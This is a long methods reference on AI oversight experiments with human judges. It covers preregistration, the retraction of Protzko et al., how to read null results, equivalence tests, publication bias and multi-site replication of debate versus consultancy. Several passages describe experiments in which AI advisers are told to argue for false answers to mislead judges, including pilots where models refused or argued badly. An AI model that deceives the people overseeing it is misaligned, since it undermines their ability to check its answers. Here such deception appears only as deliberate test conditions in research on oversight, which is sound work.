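Vaccaro writes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, and cites three papers in support, but the papers do not all agree. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found in 2021 that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. But when Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared preregistered psychology studies with studies that were not preregistered, they found that the preregistered studies had neither fewer positive results nor smaller effects, though they did have larger samples and more often included a power analysis.

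One likely reason for the difference is that journals cannot reject a registered report because of its results, while an ordinary preregistered study with a disappointing result may never be published. Researchers may also choose registered reports for riskier ideas or for replications. Neither comparison randomly assigned studies to preregistration, so neither can show how much difference the plan itself made.

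Another likely reason is that researchers often depart from their plans. In 2021, Aline Claesen and colleagues checked 27 preregistered studies from *Psychological Science*. Only two had followed their plan throughout, and only one of the others disclosed every change. Recchia's and Liu's teams list their deviations in appendices, which is unusually good by that standard.

A preregistered analysis can still be wrong. Recchia and colleagues preregistered the mixed model that produced the doubtful p-value of 0.010 in their second study. Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing a model because of its result, but a reviewer with statistical training still has to notice that this one is missing a term. Registered reports have an advantage because reviewers see the analysis while the team can still change it.

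### The retraction of Protzko et al.

The best-known claim that these practices work came from a paper that its journal later retracted. In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had tested 16 new findings and tried to replicate them, using large samples, preregistration and open methods. They reported that 86% of the replications succeeded. The co-authors included Brian Nosek, a leader of the 2015 replication project, and Leif Nelson, a co-author of *False-Positive Psychology*. Nosek's organisation, the Center for Open Science, announced the result in *The reforms are working* and presented it as evidence that low replicability is not inevitable.

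*More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023) quotes a critique by Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, who objected that an observational study could not support this causal claim. All four laboratories used the recommended practices, so there was no comparison group. Effects that were large or easy to measure might have replicated just as often without preregistration.

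Their published critique, *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, raised the more embarrassing problem that the researchers had not preregistered their analyses of replicability, although they said in their original paper that they had. Replicability was not the project's original outcome. The project began as a study of whether investigating an effect could change it.

The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation that lasted more than seven months. The retraction notice cited, among other things, "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, described reviewing the paper for the investigation. The paper claimed that the pilot studies were preregistered too, but when she looked for those preregistrations, she found only a handful. She also found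 that the paper sometimes referred to the pilot results as the original discoveries and sometimes to the results of the later tests.

The retraction removes one piece of evidence that preregistration works, but it is not evidence that preregistration fails. It also shows that even experts on the subject can describe an analysis as preregistered when it was not. The critics could prove this because the project's records were public. Readers of a judge experiment can make the same check by looking in its plan for the outcome reported in the abstract.

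Hullman came to doubt that such practices do much to improve research. In a reply to her post, Andrew Gelman wrote that preregistration can improve good science but cannot fix bad science. He had made a similar point in *Here are some ways of making your study replicable*, which lists preregistration and large samples last among six recommendations. The first four were describing the procedure clearly, using a stronger treatment, studying the people and situations where the effect should be largest, and taking better measurements before and after the treatment.

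Gelman's advice suits judge experiments. A team could, for example, measure each judge's unaided accuracy first, or choose questions that judges can't answer alone but don't find hopeless. One commenter objected that choosing people and situations in this way gives researchers more freedom to find what they want. Gelman agreed that even better experiments remain open to flexible analysis without preregistration or something like it. A team therefore does best to use pilots to improve the experiment and then fix the design before the main test.

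### Plans and exploratory work

Much research on oversight is exploratory, and critics worry that preregistration suits it badly. Khan and colleagues spent five weeks making changes before their main test, which would have made any plan written at the start obsolete. If reviewers came to treat a plan as the mark of good research, teams might avoid protocols whose problems they cannot foresee. Vaccaro takes this objection seriously and notes that some important findings about AI have come from behaviour nobody was looking for.

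The usual reply is that a plan allows exploration as long as researchers label it. For example, the first study by Recchia and colleagues made the exploratory finding that reading both arguments helped people when the model was wrong. This could matter a great deal for oversight, so researchers should run a new experiment with that comparison as its primary outcome. The second study could not serve as that experiment because it tested research suggestions instead of opposing arguments.

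Even a rule that only requires researchers to label exploratory results honestly discourages exploration a little, because these results are harder to publish than confirmed predictions. A staged plan reduces the problem. The team preregisters how the pilot will change the main experiment and keeps the pilot data out of the main test. For instance, the plan could be to replace the questions with harder ones if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

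Some critics question the statistical basis of preregistration, since a p-value comes out the same whether or not the researcher predicted the result. *The torture of straw men* responds to one such critique, by Devezer and colleagues, and argues that both main schools of statistics can justify treating a prediction differently from a pattern found by searching the data. The earlier figures on multiple testing illustrate the point. Readers who know only that one test was significant cannot tell whether the team ran one test or five, and a preregistered plan gives them that information.

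### Extending the practice to AI agents

Vaccaro proposes also preregistering behavioural experiments on AI systems, whether the systems stand in for people or are themselves the subject of study. Recruiting and paying people limits how many versions of an experiment a team can try. With AI agents, a team can run another version in seconds for pennies and leave the failed versions out of the paper.

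To show how much design choices can change a result, Vaccaro tested whether language models' estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. She combined nine models with different prompts, numbers, questions and rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some versions showed a stronger effect than people usually do, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their results as a robust finding.

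The demonstration somewhat overstates the problem. Models may really respond differently, and chance explains part of the gap between the most extreme of the 2,430 estimates. Researchers who reported all nine models would be describing real variation rather than exploiting flexibility, but readers would need to know that there were nine.

John Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary. She compares such experiments to reviews of existing studies, which researchers now often register even though anyone can redo the analysis. A more serious objection is that a team could run everything first and then preregister the version that worked. Her template therefore asks how many prompts and models the team tried beforehand and whether early results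 shaped the hypotheses. A dishonest researcher could still lie, but the answers would be public.

Sharing code does not show which versions of an experiment the researchers abandoned. Some suggest that it is enough because anyone can rerun an experiment on a model, but rerunning the shared code only repeats the final version.

Experiments with human judges and AI advisers need the same disclosure. Human judgements are expensive, but a team can test hundreds of debate prompts on model judges in an afternoon, before any human judge takes part. The preregistration should therefore state how many versions of each protocol the team tried, which model judges it used and how it chose the final prompts.

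## Null results: reporting them and telling them from weak tests

A preregistered plan records what a team meant to test, but it does not oblige the team to publish a disappointing result. When a null result (one with no significant difference) is published, readers still have to work out whether the method failed or the test was too weak to detect a difference. Averages and intervals below without a named source are this reference's own calculations and assume independent judgements unless stated otherwise.

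### Two debate experiments that found no benefit

The New York University group behind the 2023 debate experiment had already published two null results on the same kind of question. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested the simplest form of debate, in which each side makes one argument and neither replies. Fourteen freelance writers read stories from a draft of QuALITY and argued for right or wrong answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations as evidence.

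The 194 judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and had 90 seconds per question. Unlike the judges in the 2023 experiment, they could skim the story. They saw the story alone, with the quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments. Three people judged each question in each condition.

Accuracy was about 67% with the story alone, 73% with quotations and 71% with quotations and arguments. These figures are averages of the published results for three types of question, assuming that half the questions were of one type and a quarter were of each of the other two. The paper gives no intervals, but the released data cover 1,472 questions, which implies about 4,400 judgements per condition. At that sample size, the 95% interval for the effect of adding arguments to the quotations runs from about −5 to −1 points. Clustering by judge and question would widen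 the interval, but even if it quadrupled the variance, the upper end would be only about +1. A benefit of 5 points is therefore very unlikely in this setting.

The choice of baseline also matters, because the null result concerns only what arguments add to quotations. Judges with both were about 3 points more accurate than judges with the story alone, and quotations are part of any debate about a text.

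Many judges may also have paid the arguments little attention. Two full-length arguments take roughly 40 seconds to read, but median completion time was only 3 seconds longer with arguments than with quotations alone. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them partway through.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. This time they hired 32 freelance judges, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot and allowed them five minutes per judgement. Judges could also abstain. One payment scheme made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure, and a later one raised the threshold to 75%.

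When abstentions are excluded, judges who read both rounds were right 78% of the time under the first scheme, compared with 81% for those who saw only the story and quotations. Under the second scheme, both groups scored 83%. None of the differences in accuracy was significant. The arguments seem to have been good, since the researchers rated a sample above 7 out of 10 on average and most of the counter-arguments answered the argument they were meant to attack.

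The paper does not give the number of judgements, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval from it. One of its published tests implies that only 13 judges had complete data. If the effect of the arguments varied between judges with a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin would be about 3 points either side of the estimate. With a standard deviation of 15 points, it would be about 9. Depending on that variation, the result could be strong evidence against a useful benefit or almost no evidence.

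### Why the later experiment succeeded

Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why their debates helped when the earlier ones had not:

- Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater who lied always risked another round in which the opponent could expose it.
- Judges could question the debaters.
- Judges could not see the story, so they depended on what the debaters told them.

The researchers changed all three at once, so they cannot tell from their own data which change explains the result. Later work suggests the most likely explanation is that the story was hidden from the judges. Khan and colleagues found an advantage for debate with a fixed three rounds, and judges who only read the transcript did as well as those who took part. Kenton and colleagues used model judges and found that debate beat the judge working alone mainly when the text was hidden.

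The two teams also made different comparisons, so both results could be right. Parrish's team compared judges who had arguments with judges who had only evidence, whereas Michael's team compared two opposed advisers with a single one. In the two-turn paper, Parrish's team concluded that debate is not a helpful format for reading comprehension, which was too broad a conclusion for an experiment with one time limit and one baseline. They were more careful in the one-turn paper, where they described their result as weak evidence against debate in general.

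### Code debates judged by non-programmers

Judges in the story experiments lacked only information. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, a forum post by a member of the same university's alignment research group, describes an attempt to test judges who lacked skill. People who could not program saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and decided which output was correct. They could use a search engine, and language models argued for one or both outputs.

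The team ran two pilots with the same design. In each pilot, five judges who had worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments each completed two debates and two consultancies.

| Pilot | Adviser | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Harder questions | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Across the pilots combined, debate did 15 points worse than consultancy, with an interval from about −37 to +7 and a p-value of 0.34. Even that interval is too narrow, because each pilot used only four questions, and both of the wrong debate verdicts in the first pilot were on the same question.

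The team stopped because the models were bad at arguing for false answers. When a judge pressed one adviser to justify a false answer, it resorted to "abstract" and "metaphorical" readings of the code. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the prompt hinted at deception, and it sometimes switched sides on easy questions. The team tried giving the dishonest adviser a doctored step-by-step record of the program running, but this helped little. Harder questions reduced the refusals, but the honest advisers also made mistakes on them.

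The author does not count this as a negative result for debate. The team wanted to study situations where advisers can exploit a person's ignorance, so a dishonest consultant should often succeed. In this experiment, judges gave the right answer an average probability of at least 80% even when the consultant argued against it. Because judges already did well against a dishonest consultant, the experiment could not show whether adding an opponent protects them.

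This reasoning is sound, but a team that wanted debate to succeed could dismiss any unwelcome result as an invalid test. Preregistering a minimum standard for a valid test can prevent this, for example that dishonest consultants must mislead judges at least 30% of the time in a pilot before the main experiment begins. Newer models may meet such a standard more easily. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 defend false statements, with instructions to keep to a consistent line of argument so that the two debaters would not end up agreeing.

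### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

A test can fail to reach significance because the effect is tiny or because the estimate is imprecise. The p-value does not distinguish between these, but the confidence interval does. An interval from −1 to +1 point shows that any effect is small, while one from −15 to +15 is compatible with no effect or a large effect in either direction.

Carro and colleagues provide a recent example of the confusion. Some of their judges read a debate about a scientific claim and then answered a question about the same claim, while others answered a question about a related one. Final accuracy was 57.6% for the same claim and 58.4% for the related claim. The difference was not significant, with an interval from −15.0 to +13.3 percentage points, and the researchers took this to suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related claims.

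The data do not show that the benefit carries over to related claims. Judges who answered about the same claim improved by 16 points, but the interval allows judges asked about a related claim to have done 13 points worse than them, which would wipe out most of the gain. The judges asked about a related claim also did not do significantly better than guessing. The benefit may carry over, but showing this would require many more judges.

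### How an equivalence test works

Researchers use an equivalence test to check whether an effect is too small to matter. They assume at the start that the effect is large enough to matter, then look for evidence against that assumption, whereas in an ordinary test they look for evidence against the assumption that the effect is zero.

1. Before the study, the team sets the smallest effect of interest. With a threshold of 5 points, the bounds are −5 and +5.
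2. It tests whether the effect is below +5, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.
3. It tests whether the effect is above −5 in the same way.
4. If both tests are significant, the team concludes that any difference is smaller than 5 points.

A shortcut is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds, which is true exactly when both tests are significant. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error rate at its own end. A team that cares only about ruling out a benefit can skip the third step.

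If neither the ordinary test nor the equivalence test is significant, the result is inconclusive. Both can be significant in a very large study when the difference is real but small, such as half a point.

Showing that two protocols differ by less than some margin takes at least as much data as detecting a difference of that size. If two protocols are equally accurate at about 79%, a team needs roughly 1,140 judgements per protocol for 80% power to show that they differ by less than 5 points. Detecting a rise from 79% to 84% with the same power takes 943 judgements per protocol.

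### A worked example

The second study by Recchia and colleagues tested whether research suggestions written by GPT-4 helped people check its answers. Average accuracy was 73% with the suggestions (standard deviation 6 points) and 74% without them (standard deviation 4). The following calculation assumes 53 people in each group:

1. The standard error of the difference is √(6²/53 + 4²/53), or 0.99 points.
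2. The difference is −1 point, so the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +1.
3. The 90% interval runs from −2.6 to +0.6, well within bounds of −5 and +5.

The researchers designed the study to detect a gain of about 8 points. The data rule out a gain of that size, which lies nine standard errors above the estimate. The published means are rounded, and the reported p-value of 0.19 implies an unrounded difference of about −1.3 points, which would shift the interval down slightly. The 5-point bounds come from the earlier example on training labels, because the researchers did not set their own. Bounds chosen after the results are known are as open to abuse as any other late choice, and bounds of 2 points would have made this result inconclusive.

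The interval also treats the 48 questions as fixed. If the effect of the suggestions varied between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, a 95% interval that included this variation would run from about −4.5 to +2.5 points, which still excludes a 5-point gain.

The study turned out far more precise than planned. Its stated power of 90% implies that the team expected a standard deviation of about 13 points in accuracy between people. The standard deviation was close to that, at 12 points, among the ten people who worked without any AI. Seeing GPT-4's answers seems to have made people's accuracy much more alike, probably because most people usually accepted those answers, which were right 75% of the time. The null result is therefore informative about giving these suggestions to people inclined to trust the model. Better suggestions might still help, as might the same suggestions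 given to more sceptical people.

The first study by the same team, by contrast, found no overall advantage for either method it tested but did not rule out a benefit as large as the one in the main debate experiments. Final accuracy was 73% for people who had read the model's arguments for both answers and 69% for people who had not. The published margins give an interval of about −2 to +10 points for the difference.

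The table applies the same check to other null results. The estimates give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Null result | Estimate | 95% interval | Rules out a 5-point benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one-turn arguments | About −3 | −5 to −1, or −6 to +1 with heavy clustering | Yes |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn arguments | −3 and 0 | Not enough published data | Unknown |
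| Michael and colleagues, debate against consultancy with GPT-4 | −2 | −15 to +11 | No |
| *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, debate against consultancy | −15 | −37 to +7 | No |
| Recchia and colleagues, arguments for both answers | +4 | −2 to +10 | No |
| Recchia and colleagues, research suggestions | −1 | −3 to +1 | Yes |

### Publication bias

Publication bias arises when a study's result affects whether anyone publishes it. Suppose debate truly raises accuracy from 79% to 84%, and ten teams each test it with 150 judgements per protocol. Each team has only 20% power, and a difference must reach about 9 points to be significant. The ten estimates might be −2, 0, 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 13 points.

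The ten estimates average 5 points, which is the true benefit, but only the last two are significant. If only those two are published, readers see an average benefit of 11.5 points, more than double the truth, though no team has done anything dishonest. Pooling all ten gives a clear benefit, with an interval of about 2 to 8 points, so the eight nonsignificant results are not evidence against debate.

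If debate had no effect, there would still be a 22% chance that at least one of the ten teams found a significant result in its favour. Readers who saw only a paper reporting that result could not tell whether debate had an effect.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 randomly chosen ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports. Of the ordinary papers, 96% supported their first hypothesis, compared with only 44% of the registered reports. Because there were only 71 registered reports, the 44% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, which is small next to the 52-point gap.

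Scheel and colleagues think that less publication bias and fewer false positives are plausibly part of the explanation. Even if every hypothesis in psychology were true, the share of significant results could not exceed the average power of the studies, which is known to be low. Scheel concludes in *Positive result rates in psychology* that the 96% is at odds with this low power and that researchers probably under-report negative results.

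### What nobody knows about oversight research

Some null results on oversight are public, but often by luck. Both papers led by Parrish appeared at workshops, and the code debates were reported only in a forum post. Bowman (2022) explained in *A Small Negative Result on Debate* that he would not usually have written up the one-turn experiment so early, but did so because some of his co-authors had their own constraints.

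In a comment under Bowman's post, Beth Barnes wrote that earlier debates about a short story had led her team to doubt that debate would work reliably on such questions. The human debaters often could not explain why they thought a passage implied something, so they could not defend the claim. Paul Christiano, who referred to her negative results in his own comment, said it was a shame that people do not normally publish early-stage and negative results.

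After the two-turn experiment, Bowman wrote that the group was still broadly optimistic about debate and was searching for other settings in a "fail-fast" style. This is a sensible way to find a task worth studying, but when a group tries several settings and then publishes a success, readers need to know how many it abandoned and why.

Nobody knows how many human-judge experiments teams have started and dropped. No register lists them, and companies can run such tests internally without disclosing them. Statistical methods for detecting missing studies need many published ones, but only a handful of experiments have compared debate and consultancy with human judges. So the lack of further published failures is weak evidence that none occurred.

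A single null result could overturn the 2023 finding. If another team had run an experiment of the same size and found no difference, the combined estimate would be 5 points, with an interval from about −2 to +12, which includes zero. There is no evidence that such an experiment exists. The larger experiment by Khan and colleagues is less vulnerable to a missing null result, partly because the team also published its seven preliminary experiments.

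### Practical remedies

The most useful step would be a public list of human-judge experiments, with an entry for each one as soon as the first paid judge starts. The entry would give the question, the protocols, the planned number of judgements and the start date. When the work ended, the team would add the result or the reason for stopping. For the code debates, the final version could be as short as this:

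> In this experiment, people who cannot program judged debates about code. Two pilots finished, with 20 debates and 20 consultancies in total. The judges were right in 16 of the debates and 19 of the consultancies. The experiment was stopped because the models argued badly for false answers.

Entries in a list of experiments could stay sealed for a year, since some teams would object to revealing their ideas to competitors. To avoid filling up with trivial trials, the list should start with experiments that use paid judges and leave out tests among colleagues. A voluntary list will miss some studies, and teams with embarrassing results have the most reason to stay off it. Funders could improve coverage by making an entry a condition of their grants. Even an incomplete list would let readers count the listed experiments that started but never reported a result.

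Teams can also make their published null results more useful. A short report should give the number of judges, questions and judgements in each condition, the estimate with its interval, and the smallest effect of interest. It should also show whether the experiment created the problem the protocol was meant to solve, for example by reporting how often dishonest consultants fooled the judge. If teams release every judgement, with anonymous codes for judges and questions, others can account for clustering and combine several small studies.

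Most experiments cannot support a conclusion as broad as "Debate does not help." It is more useful to write "Arguments added less than 2 points to accuracy when judges could skim the story for 90 seconds," because the next team can then see how large an effect the data exclude and which conditions they might change.

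## Repeating a judge experiment at one site and at many

A team that repeats an experiment has to decide how much to keep the same. In a direct replication, new participants go through the same procedure. In a conceptual replication, researchers test the same idea in a new way, perhaps with another subject or another kind of adviser. Figures below without a named source are this reference's own calculations.

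### How the debate experiments relate to each other

The three main debate experiments are conceptual replications of one another. Khan and colleagues kept the 2023 dataset but changed the advisers, the format and the judges, while Rahman and colleagues changed the subject matter as well.

All three teams found an advantage for debate, so the advantage probably doesn't depend on science fiction or on human debaters. But no team repeated another's experiment, so their agreement doesn't show that repeating the 2023 procedure would give the same result. Khan and colleagues' series of preliminary experiments comes closest to a direct replication, though it was not independent of their main test.

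A failed conceptual replication is harder to interpret than a failed direct one, because the change in design may explain the failure. When Parrish's group found no benefit from debate, supporters of debate could attribute this to the design, which let judges skim the story. That explanation is plausible, but researchers who explain away every failure like this while counting every success as a replication can never find out that they are wrong.

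A direct replication usually needs more data than the original. FORRT's *Preregistration and Registered (Replication) Reports*, a guide from an organisation that teaches open research practices, describes one way to choose the sample size. The replication team calculates the effect size that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting, then tests whether the true effect is smaller. If it is, the original study was too weak to support its claim.

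The 2023 experiment had 33% power to detect a difference of about 8 points. If debate has no effect, a replication needs about 625 sessions, 2.5 times the original sample, to have 80% power to show that the difference is below 8 points. FORRT recommends 95% power, which takes 4.5 times the original sample, or 1,125 sessions. Even then, the replication might not rule out a useful benefit of 5 or 6 points. Ruling out a 5-point benefit with 80% power takes about 820 judgements per protocol.

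### What multi-site projects found

In a multi-site replication, several teams run the same protocol, then pool and compare their results. This gives a more precise estimate than one team could usually get alone, and it shows whether the effect varies between sites.

*Many Labs 2* (2018) retested 28 psychology findings in 125 samples, with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Each finding was tested in about half of the samples, or roughly 7,600 people. Reviewers checked the protocols in advance. Fifteen of the 28 findings (54%) replicated, a rate close to those of the other large projects in psychology. Low power cannot explain the 13 failures, because each finding was tested on so many people.

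The teams measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The median d fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications, and nine effects reversed direction. In a judge experiment with an average accuracy of 79%, a d of 0.60 is a difference of about 24 percentage points, and a d of 0.15 is a difference of about 6.

The *Many Labs 2* results give little support to researchers' common explanation that an effect failed to replicate because it exists only in some places or populations. Eleven of the 28 effects varied significantly between sites, but most of those were among the largest effects, and only one had an average near zero. Taking part online rather than in a laboratory also made little difference.

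Tau, the standard deviation of the true effect across sites, exceeded 0.20 for only one finding and was around 0.10 for eight others. If tau is on the same scale as d, a value of 0.10 corresponds to about 4 points of judge accuracy, and 0.20 to about 8. So a real debate effect could plausibly vary by several points from site to site.

The finding that culture mattered little is less secure. *A Problem in Theory and More* argues that the project's design was poorly suited to testing differences between populations, and that a reanalysis fixing only some of its problems is not enough. A team that wants to know whether debate helps some groups more than others should choose sites that differ in the relevant way, instead of recruiting whoever volunteers.

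### What a standing network learned from babies

ManyBabies, founded in 2015, is a permanent network that runs one multi-site study of infants after another, whereas *Many Labs 2* was a single project. The network now involves more than 800 researchers in over 50 countries, according to *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026).

In the network's first study, 67 laboratories tested whether babies prefer the sing-song speech that adults use with infants. *Quantifying sources of variability in infancy research* reports that they do, with a d of 0.35 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.42), compared with an average of 0.67 in earlier studies. The preference was stronger in older babies and in laboratories where babies had to turn their heads towards the sound.

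Later ManyBabies studies were less encouraging. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* reports a test in 37 laboratories of whether babies prefer a character who helps another up a hill over one who pushes it down. Of the 567 babies in the analysis, 49.34% chose the helper, almost exactly the 50% expected by chance.

*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) tested a famous claim from 1999 that seven-month-olds can learn abstract rules from sequences of syllables. In the original experiments, 46 of 48 babies listened longer to sequences that broke the rule they had heard. Dozens of later studies used other sounds, pictures or babies of other ages, and a meta-analysis of 91 studies found a positive average effect of 0.25 standard deviations. But when 30 laboratories tested 839 babies under a registered report and analysed data from 650, they found strong evidence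 of no effect, with no sign of rule learning in 30 of the 31 samples.

Dozens of published variations made rule learning in babies look well established, but a single planned study with a fixed analysis found no evidence of it. This is a warning for debate research, where the evidence also consists of a few conceptual replications, mostly positive. Visser and colleagues call their study a conceptual replication because they created new syllables to suit babies from many language backgrounds, so the original effect may depend on details that they changed.

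McMillan and colleagues add that larger samples did not fix poor measures. Babies' preferences were so inconsistent from one test to the next that the network could learn little about individual babies, however many it tested. Judge experiments have the advantage that adults can follow instructions and their answers are either right or wrong. But more judges would not help if the questions don't create the problem that oversight is meant to solve, such as advisers being able to deceive people.

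The first ManyBabies study also shows a drawback of standardisation. Every laboratory played the same recordings of North American English, and babies who heard that kind of English at home showed a stronger preference for infant-directed speech. English debates about American science fiction could similarly suit judges at some sites better than others. Translating the debates would help judges whose first language isn't English, but it would also change the arguments.

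### The Mechanical Turk replications

Many judge experiments recruit people through online platforms, so replications of online experiments are the closest match to them. In 2024, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues published *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They identified 41 Amazon Mechanical Turk experiments reported in the journal PNAS between 2015 and 2018, and invited social scientists to bet on which results would replicate.

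The team repeated the 12 experiments with the highest market prices, the 12 with the lowest and 2 chosen at random. Fourteen of the 26 (54%) replicated, and the average effect was 45% of its original size. Even the effects that replicated were about 70% of their original size. The replications averaged 1,018 participants, compared with 292 in the originals.

The team deliberately chose extremes, so the 54% does not estimate the replication rate of online experiments in general. Ten of the 12 experiments that traders trusted most replicated, compared with 4 of the 12 they trusted least. Still, the overall rate is similar to that for laboratory experiments, so online data do not seem to be much worse.

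If debate's 10-point advantage shrank to 45% of its size, it would be 4.5 points, less than the 5.4 points needed to justify debate's extra time in the earlier example on training labels. If it shrank only to 70%, it would be 7 points, which would still justify the extra time. The average shrinkage in other fields does not predict what would happen to debate's advantage.

Holzmeister and colleagues planned for 90% power to detect two thirds of each original effect. For the 2023 debate experiment, two thirds of the effect is 6.7 points. Detecting that with 90% power would take about 730 independent judgements per protocol, several times as many as the original had.

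### Saved transcripts and withdrawn models

A psychologist can usually rebuild an old experiment from its materials, but the AI adviser in a judge experiment may no longer exist, because providers withdraw models or change them without notice. Lin therefore recommends archiving the raw outputs as well as the prompts, settings and query dates.

Saved transcripts avoid part of this problem. Any team can show a saved debate to new judges, even after the model is no longer available. Every site also uses the same transcripts, so differences between sites come from the judges and local procedures, not from variation in the model's arguments.

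Different kinds of repeat test different claims:

| What the team repeats | What is new | What a similar result would support |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis | Nothing | The published numbers follow from the data |
| The judging, with saved transcripts | Judges | Other people respond to these arguments in the same way |
| The protocol, with the same model and questions | Judges and transcripts | The result does not depend on a few unusual transcripts |
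| The protocol, with the same model and new questions | Judges, transcripts and questions | The result holds for other questions of the same kind |
| The protocol, with a newer model | Judges, transcripts and adviser | Debate still helps when the adviser is more capable |
| The idea, on another subject | Nearly everything | An opponent helps judges more generally |

Judges who read saved transcripts cannot ask their own questions. This may matter little for debate, since Khan and colleagues found that judges who only read the transcript were as accurate as those who took part. It matters more for consultancy, where questioning is the judge's main defence, so a replication would need transcripts in which a model asked the questions, as in Khan and colleagues' static consultancies.

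Another problem with transcripts of live sessions is that they reflect the original judge's choices. In the 2023 experiment, judges decided when to stop, so each transcript ends where its judge felt sure enough. A new judge reading the transcript cannot ask for another round. A team that plans to share its transcripts should therefore also record some sessions with a fixed number of rounds.

Old transcripts also cannot show whether debate works with current models, so the best replication would include both old and new ones. Suppose half the judges read archived transcripts and the other half read debates and consultancies that a current model wrote from the same prompts. If debate helps with the old transcripts but not with the new ones, the change of model is the likely reason. If it helps with neither, the original result may have been due to chance or to the original judges. Without the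 archived transcripts, the team could not tell these two cases apart.

FORRT describes a similar difficulty with outdated materials in psychology. Participants in one older study had to value a ten-year-old Opel Kadett from 1987 in German marks. A modern team would need a different car and currency, but original papers rarely specify what would make a suitable replacement. Researchers running a judge experiment should state how capable the adviser must be, for example by specifying how often a dishonest consultant must mislead judges. Later teams could then choose a suitable model even if the original is no longer available.

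### A design with six sites

Suppose six sites each recruit 60 judges, and every judge reads eight saved transcripts, half of them debates and half consultancies. The transcripts cover 96 stories with one question each, and no judge sees the same story twice. That makes 2,880 judgements, or 1,440 per protocol.

Each story needs three transcripts: a debate, a consultancy with an honest consultant and a consultancy with a lying one. About half of the story's consultancy judges read the honest consultancy, and the rest read the dishonest one. With only one consultancy per story, debate would look very useful on stories where the consultant lied and useless on the others, which would add a large and avoidable source of variation between stories.

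The squared standard error has the same form as in the earlier power calculations, with sites in place of judges:

SE² = τ_S²/S + τ_K²/K + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n.

Here S is the number of stories, K the number of sites and n the number of judgements per protocol. The benefit of debate has a standard deviation of τ_S between stories and τ_K between sites. Assume that these are 10 points and 5 points, and that accuracy is 84% in debate and 74% in consultancy:

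1. Stories contribute 10²/96 = 1.0.
2. Sites contribute 5²/6 = 4.2.
3. Individual judgements contribute 0.327/1,440, or 2.3 in squared percentage points.
4. The total is 7.5, and its square root is 2.7 points.

Sites account for 56% of the total, even though the variation between them is a modest 5 points, because there are only six sites but 96 stories. If debate's benefit also varied between judges with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error would rise only to 2.8.

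| Sites | Judges per site | Stories | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 96 | 5.3 points |
| 6 | 60 | 96 | 2.7 points |
| 6 | 60 | 192 | 2.6 points |
| 6 | 120 | 96 | 2.5 points |
| 12 | 30 | 96 | 2.3 points |
| 12 | 60 | 96 | 2.1 points |

Spreading the same 360 judges over 12 sites reduces the standard error more than doubling the number of judges at six sites. With six sites, the standard error would not fall below 2.3 points however many judges took part.

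A single site with 360 judges does worst, and its researchers would not notice because they cannot see variation between sites. They would calculate a standard error of 1.8 points from their data. The resulting interval would be about right for their own site but far too narrow for a claim about judges elsewhere.

The team has to estimate the variation between sites from only six results, which raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 1.96 to about 2.4. The interval would extend about 6.5 points on either side of the estimate. Power would be about 87% for a true difference of 10 points, but only about 35% for a difference of 5. Detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power would take about 20 sites of this size.

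The design also has only moderate power to detect differences between sites. If the true standard deviation between sites were 5 points, the standard heterogeneity test would detect the variation about 56% of the time. A nonsignificant result would therefore not show that debate works equally well at every site.

These results depend on the assumed standard deviation of 5 points between sites, which is slightly more than was typical of the more variable effects in *Many Labs 2*. If it were only 2 points, the standard error would be 2.0, and adding judges would help more than adding sites.

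Six universities that all recruit from Prolific would in effect be sampling one site six times. They would probably find little variation between sites but learn nothing about other kinds of judges. Better sites would differ in country, recruitment method or how much their judges know. One site could use law students and another professional annotators.

FORRT recommends that every site preregister its own study and analysis scripts, so that nobody can stop early or drop a site after seeing unwelcome results. The guide also suggests running sites in sequence instead of all at once. If judges at the first site misunderstand the instructions, later sites can use clearer ones.

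### What the six-site design would cost

A transcript of the length Khan and colleagues used has up to 900 words and takes about four minutes to read. Eight of them, with instructions, practice and time to decide, should take about an hour. The estimate below assumes that judges earn $15 an hour, that the platform adds a third, and that staff cost $50 an hour:

- Paying 360 judges costs $7,200.
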